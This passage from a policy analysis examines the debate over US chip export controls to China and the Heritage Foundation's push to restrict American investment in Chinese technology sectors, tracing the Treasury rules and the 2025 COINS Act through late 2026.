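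Smith and Burack also cite DeepSeek as "definitive proof" that a shortage of compute is slowing China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. DeepSeek also delayed a model after trouble training it on Chinese chips, which were less stable than Nvidia's and had slower connections and worse software. This is good evidence that the controls hurt, because DeepSeek has little reason to invent a weakness in China's own chips. It does not show how long the controls delay China, and DeepSeek had its earlier successes despite them.

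### Could sales keep China dependent?

Huang's side also argues that selling China plenty of chips will keep it "addicted" to American technology and discourage it from developing its own. Smith and Burack call this fanciful. China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, and in 2020 Xi told officials and industry to replace foreign technology with a supply system China controls. By October 2025 China had barred its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and RTX Pro 6000D chips. Smith and Burack expect China to buy American chips only until Huawei can replace them.

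China's refusal of most H200s supports their prediction, though it came sooner than they expected. They thought Beijing was still allowing imports of chips that China could not yet match, and the H200 was one of those. China was willing to go without better chips to build up its own suppliers. Brookings compares this to how China kept out Visa and Mastercard for years while its domestic network, UnionPay, caught up.

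Brookings gives another reason for the refusal. The United States allowed the H20, banned it, then allowed it again, so Chinese officials had good reason to fear that Washington would cut off the H200 as soon as Chinese companies relied on it. On this view, American controls helped cause the separation that Smith and Burack consider inevitable. Both explanations are partly right. China's drive for self-sufficiency began years before the 2022 controls, but Nvidia still earned 20–25 percent of its revenue there until those controls took effect. McGuire suspected that China refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. That looks less likely now that China has refused most of the better chips too.

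China's refusal to buy also makes the dispute less urgent. If China buys few chips, allowing sales does less harm than Heritage feared, and Nvidia earns less than it hoped.

### Chips withheld from American buyers

Smith and Burack find scarcity a "particularly compelling" reason to limit exports. Huang had said that "everything is sold out", though Nvidia later tried to take this back. Every batch of B30As for China would use manufacturing capacity that could serve American or allied customers.

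CNAS adds detail to this argument, noting that the H200 uses the same TSMC production process and advanced packaging as the superior Blackwell chips. TSMC's chief executive said that the company's most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which makes roughly 60 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold out through 2026. CNAS therefore doubts that any exporter could honestly certify that sales to China would not affect American supply.

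The argument would not apply to chips already in a warehouse, and it would no longer hold if supply caught up with demand. It also gives no reason to treat China differently from any other foreign buyer, so Smith and Burack need their security argument to explain why chips can be sold to Germany but not to China.

### The case for selling

The commercial argument builds on the chip companies' warning that lost sales mean less research. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in 2025 by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues that the American market is too small to pay for each new generation of chips and that the H20 ban penalised Nvidia for following the rules. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

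Scarcity weakens this argument for now. When Nvidia stopped selling the H200 to China, its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that orders for newer chips would protect its revenue, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But the costs rise steeply as controls spread to other countries. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule on remote access could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Castro (2026), in ITIF's *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, warns that sweeping new restrictions would help Nvidia's Chinese competitors and prefers targeted enforcement.

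A more serious objection is that controls speed up the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back. TSMC used to make Huawei's Ascend chips. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China and kept improving the design. Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia chips must turn to Huawei, and their orders fund its next generation of chips. CSIS's *Export Controls* also says that the controls pushed China to accelerate its efforts.

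Smith and Burack reply that Chinese suppliers cannot yet meet demand at home. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, a ban on Nvidia hardly adds to its sales. Huawei's main bottlenecks are chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, which are also under US export controls. This argument is persuasive in the short run. Over a decade, a guaranteed market would encourage investment and lead Chinese programmers to write software for Huawei's chips. But Beijing itself now guarantees Huawei that market, so allowing H200 sales does little to take it away.

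ITIF would rather restrict exports of chipmaking machines than of chips, arguing that it is easier "to control the fishing rod than the fish", while Heritage wants to restrict both.

Opponents of the controls also point to China's models. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which it says codes about as well as American models despite using only Chinese chips. DeepSeek has since optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei chips. These are real achievements, but Brookings concedes that limited compute keeps Chinese models months behind. Some Chinese developers have also found ways around the controls. The letter that Heritage Action signed cites reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was trained on banned Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China. Such cases are evidence of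 poor enforcement rather than of China's ability to do without American chips.

### Has AI progress stalled?

In February 2026 Brookings argued that strict controls made sense only if superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every mental task, was close. In that case, delaying China by a few years might give America a permanent advantage. But Brookings thought progress had "hit a wall" and models were becoming interchangeable.

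After the developments of late 2026, Brookings can no longer base its argument on a plateau in AI progress, although none of them proves that superintelligence is near. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

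Much of AI's rapid progress comes from better algorithms, so that progress does not automatically vindicate chip controls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains. Algorithms are much harder to stop at a border than chips, and a Chinese company that learns a better method can get more from the hardware it has.

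Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test new methods, and AI agents that do research need it to run. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, treats the possibility that AI could improve itself as central to the debate over American controls. If AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can also find better algorithms faster. That strengthens Heritage's case, although Smith and Burack do not make this argument.

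### When Heritage would change course

Smith does not want the controls to last forever. He writes that the United States will have to re-evaluate and update them if China can make "competitive substitutes for U.S. chips at comparable scale and reliability". He does not say what counts as comparable, or whether updating the controls would mean loosening them.

China is a long way from meeting the condition on scale, since Huawei produces 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as America. It is also far behind on performance. McGuire calculates from the companies' published plans that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's planned chips for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C. Reliability is harder to judge. DeepSeek's work on V4 suggests that Huawei's chips have become more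 dependable for running models, but training is more demanding, and DeepSeek had trouble training on them in 2025.

Huawei says that a new design that stacks chips will let it match TSMC's future 1.4-nanometre technology by 2031. If it succeeds, it will still have to make the chips in large numbers. Huawei would have a much easier target if Smith meant the chips that America is willing to sell. Its planned rival to the H200 should be widely available in 2028.

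## Restricting American investment in China

An American company needs a licence from BIS to sell a controlled technology to a Chinese firm. For years, however, an American investor could pay the same firm to develop that technology in China without reporting the deal. In *The Truth About Investment in China*, Burack (2024) argues that Congress should close this gap. The main restriction before 2025 was President Trump's November 2020 order barring Americans from buying the securities of named Chinese companies with military ties.

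Investors bring contacts, advice and credibility as well as money, and a young company may need these more than the money. At a January 2024 hearing, recorded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might* (2024), Peter Harrell, a former economic official in the Biden White House, gave the example of SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance company. SenseTime attracted American investment as early as 2017. The US government did not learn until 2019 that the company was involved in surveillance in Xinjiang, and restricted exports to it only then.

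### From case-by-case approval to outright bans

In its 2023 report, the Heritage Foundation proposed requiring Americans to disclose significant investments in China and other countries of concern. Large investments in critical sectors would also need advance approval, under a presumption of denial, and investors would have to tell the government who their Chinese partners were and how the money would be used. The approval process would cover joint ventures, and investors who evaded it through offshore financial centres would face severe penalties. Heritage left Congress to define "large" and "critical".

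Unlike its chapter on export controls, Heritage's chapter on investment mentions only the costs to China. Investment rules also have costs in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) reports that some American business groups fear foreign rivals will take any market share that American companies give up in China.

Burack's March 2024 brief dropped case-by-case approval. He wanted investors to notify the government of risky investments, and he wanted the government to ban all investment in sectors that produce dual-use technology. He listed eleven such sectors: AI, semiconductors, quantum technology, high-performance computing, data storage, robotics, space, remote sensing, biotechnology (including pharmaceuticals), new materials and advanced communications.

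A ban suits Heritage, which has a low opinion of licensing officials, because it gives them no applications to approve. It is also simpler to run. Willems argued in *Willems testifies to the House Financial Services Committee* that clear prohibitions would burden government and business less than a "bureaucratic review mechanism". But a ban on the whole pharmaceutical sector would stop Americans from financing a Chinese cancer drug as well as research with military uses. Harrell supported rules for whole sectors but urged Congress to start with a few, since agencies and companies would have a lot to learn.

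### How much money is at stake

Heritage's 2023 report puts American portfolio investment in China, excluding Hong Kong, at $1.15 trillion in 2020. That is almost ten times American direct investment in mainland China, which the Commerce Department put at about $118 billion in 2021.

The comparison is rough because the figures are for different years and value investments differently. The Commerce Department counts direct investment at historical cost, while the portfolio figure reflects market prices, which were high for Chinese shares in 2020. The $1.15 trillion almost certainly includes companies such as Alibaba that operate in China but are registered in the Cayman Islands, because American holdings of securities issued in mainland China were much smaller.

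Both figures are stocks, the value of what Americans owned at one time. Burack's brief gives a flow: "as much as $2 trillion–$3 trillion or more" went into China over a decade. A flow can exceed the stock if investors also withdraw money, but withdrawn money no longer finances anything in China. Burack also says that much of this investment supported China's military capabilities, which the totals cannot show. The 2023 report is more careful, saying that not all the money helps the army or the police. It adds, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that even 10 percent would exceed $100 billion.

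The portfolio holdings are also less important than their size suggests. When an American buys existing shares on an exchange, the money goes to the seller. The company benefits only indirectly, through a higher share price, which makes it cheaper to raise new money and lets early investors sell at a profit. Direct investment and venture capital are smaller but more likely to bring the expertise that worries Heritage.

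### The dispute among Republicans

The main Republican opponent of Heritage's approach was Patrick McHenry of North Carolina, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee until January 2025. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, supported rules for whole sectors and named Heritage as an ally. His committee unanimously approved a bill in November 2023, but negotiators left it out of that year's defence bill.

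McHenry argued that investment gives Americans influence. In a letter to colleagues quoted by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, he said it was desirable to have "Americans on the boards of Chinese companies spreading Western standards". Burack replies that decades of trade and investment have left China more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad. He adds that the Communist Party will never let foreigners control its technology firms, and points to its detention of foreign executives and the party cells inside private companies. The evidence supports Burack on China's political direction and on the limits of foreign control. American directors may have improved the conduct of some companies, but McHenry's side needed to show that they had.

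Burack's opponents also said that the Treasury had no data to justify restrictions. He answers that the data were poor because nobody had to report the investments, and that the same politicians were blocking a reporting requirement. This is a good argument for requiring notification, but it does not justify a ban. Scissors (2024), in *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing*, also criticizes American funding for China, but says the government lacked the basic information to decide what restrictions, "if any", it needed. Reporting has since begun, and the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) lists about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, or roughly five a month.

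McHenry said American investment had reached a ten-year low. Bauerle Danzman (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, confirms that new investments giving Americans an active role had fallen substantially, probably because of American policy and China's crackdown on its technology companies. Heritage's trillion-dollar figure measures accumulated, mostly passive holdings, so it and McHenry's claim can both be true.

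Opponents had also asked for "a single real-world example" of harm, and Burack offers two. American venture capital supported the chipmaker SMIC for years before the Pentagon blacklisted it. BlackRock, the American asset manager, invested more than $429 million in companies that a House committee considered a threat to American interests. SMIC is a valid example, although Burack doesn't show how much the American money helped it. The BlackRock figure shows where money went, but not that any company gained new technology from it.

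Finally, McHenry's side preferred sanctions that forbid investment in named Chinese companies, which they called a proven method. Burack replies that sanctions come too late, after a company has developed the technology, and that Chinese firms evade them through subsidiaries. SenseTime's history supports his point about timing, since officials could not have sanctioned the company in 2017 for conduct they discovered in 2019.

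Burack also complains that the government refuses to use its sanctions powers, even against known military companies such as Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras. McCaul told the January 2024 hearing that the Treasury had declined his request to sanction the company. This is weaker evidence for sector rules, because the Treasury would have to write and enforce those too. Burack's brief also overlooks that sanctions can easily cover shares on a stock exchange, which the sector rules have so far exempted. He is right that the government can use both sanctions and sector rules.

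### The Treasury rule of October 2024

President Biden had not waited for Congress. In August 2023 he signed Executive Order 14105, which directed the Treasury to regulate American investment in three Chinese sectors: semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury issued its rule on 28 October 2024, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule bans the riskiest investments and requires investors to report others, without case-by-case review. It covers share purchases in private companies, joint ventures, new facilities and some loans.

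Burack (2024), in *Congress Should Strengthen Treasury's Investment Restrictions for China*, welcomed the rule but thought it far too narrow. His main criticisms were:

- The rule exempts publicly traded securities, which account for most American investment in China.
- It omits biotechnology, even though it has stricter limits for AI systems trained on biological data.
- It does not ban investment in companies that make older "legacy" chips, which countless products need. Investors only have to report it.
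- Parts of its AI test apply only if the developer designs a system exclusively for military, intelligence or surveillance work, or intends it for such work.

Burack's criticism of the AI test is strong. Most AI systems have many uses, so a developer can truthfully say that a system is not exclusively military, and an investor can rarely prove what the developer intends. But the rule also bans investment in developers of any AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, whatever its purpose. That limit covers the largest general models, but it would have missed DeepSeek's V3, the basis of the company's breakthrough model of January 2025. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained V3 with about a third of the limit, so an American would only have had to report an investment in a company developing such a model.

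The House Financial Services Committee took the opposite view on securities. In a statement, it welcomed the exemption, said restricting traded shares would reflect "a complete misunderstanding of capital markets", and repeated the case for sanctions.

Burack also objects that the rule is stricter for companies already under American sanctions, which he reads as an admission that investments in other companies are dangerous too. That reading goes too far, because officials can reasonably treat a known military supplier more strictly than a company with no such record. His objection depends on Heritage's view that the party can put any Chinese company to military use.

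### The 2025 law and the 2026 proposal

In December 2024, after the annual defence bill omitted a bipartisan deal on investment in China, Heritage's lobbying arm, Heritage Action, urged Congress to add the deal to the year-end spending package. It called the issue the "most urgent, essential national security priority" of the year. Congressional leaders included the deal, then dropped it after Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package as a whole.

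A year later Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, as part of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The House approved the defence act by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Trump signed it on 18 December 2025.

Congress adopted both sides' methods. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025) requires Americans to report investments in semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems within 30 days of completing them, unless the Treasury bans those investments. The Treasury may add other sectors. The rest of the Act, in the U.S. Congress' *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (2025), lets the president forbid Americans from buying significant amounts of shares or debt in Chinese defence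 and surveillance companies.

Under the Act, the Treasury "may" prohibit investments and the president "may" impose sanctions, but neither is required to, so a later administration could relax the bans and sanctions without asking Congress. The Act expires after seven years.

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed much tougher rules under the Act. They would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. The Treasury now calls an AI system a "super intelligence system", after Trump renamed the technology by executive order in September. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the Treasury dropped the calculation limits because AI is changing too fast for any single measure to identify advanced models. The new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

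The proposal would also ban investment in much of Chinese biotechnology. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) lists pharmaceutical compounds, biofuels and brain–computer interfaces among the activities the proposal covers. Liu (2026) reports in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* that drug companies could still license medicines from China. According to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), the rules would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would continue to exempt stock purchases.

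The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the Treasury must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. The 2024 rule applies until the new ones take effect.

| Heritage's demand | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of significant investments (2023) | Partly met. Investors must report deals in certain sectors, but only after completing them. |
| Prior approval under a presumption of denial (2023) | Not adopted. The rules ban a deal, require a report or leave it alone. |
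| Coverage of joint ventures (2023) | Met. |
| Severe penalties for evasion (2023) | Largely met. The law forbids evasion and allows large fines and forced sales. |
| Bans in eleven sectors (March 2024) | Partly met. The proposal has no separate category for data storage, remote sensing, communications, advanced materials or space, though it reaches robotics through AI. |
| A broader AI test (November 2024) | Met if the Treasury adopts its proposed ban. |
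| Restrictions on biotechnology (November 2024) | Largely met if the Treasury adopts its proposal. |
| A ban on investment in older chips (November 2024) | Mostly unmet. Investors would generally have to report it. |
| Coverage of traded securities (November 2024) | Not met, although the president may sanction named companies. |

The proposal would bar Americans from making some investments that would otherwise only have to be reported, including those in older chips, if the company is on the Entity List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Rhodium notes that the ban would also apply if one of the company's affiliates or subsidiaries were listed, which partly answers Burack's complaint about evasion through subsidiaries.

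For AI, the proposal would almost reverse the gap Heritage complained about. Americans could not buy a stake in a private Chinese AI developer, but Nvidia could still sell that developer H200s with a licence. If Chinese developers' greatest shortage is compute, as Smith and Burack argue, the chips would help them more than American investment would.

Traded shares remain the largest gap by value. The Treasury said its 2024 rule focused on investments likely to bring both money and intangible benefits, and ordinary share purchases rarely bring intangible benefits. That is a sound reason to restrict direct investment first, but a weaker reason to exempt new shares that a Chinese company sells to the public, because the company receives the money from those sales. A rule that covered new share issues but not trading in existing shares would meet much of Burack's objection and cost American investors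 far less than a rule covering both.
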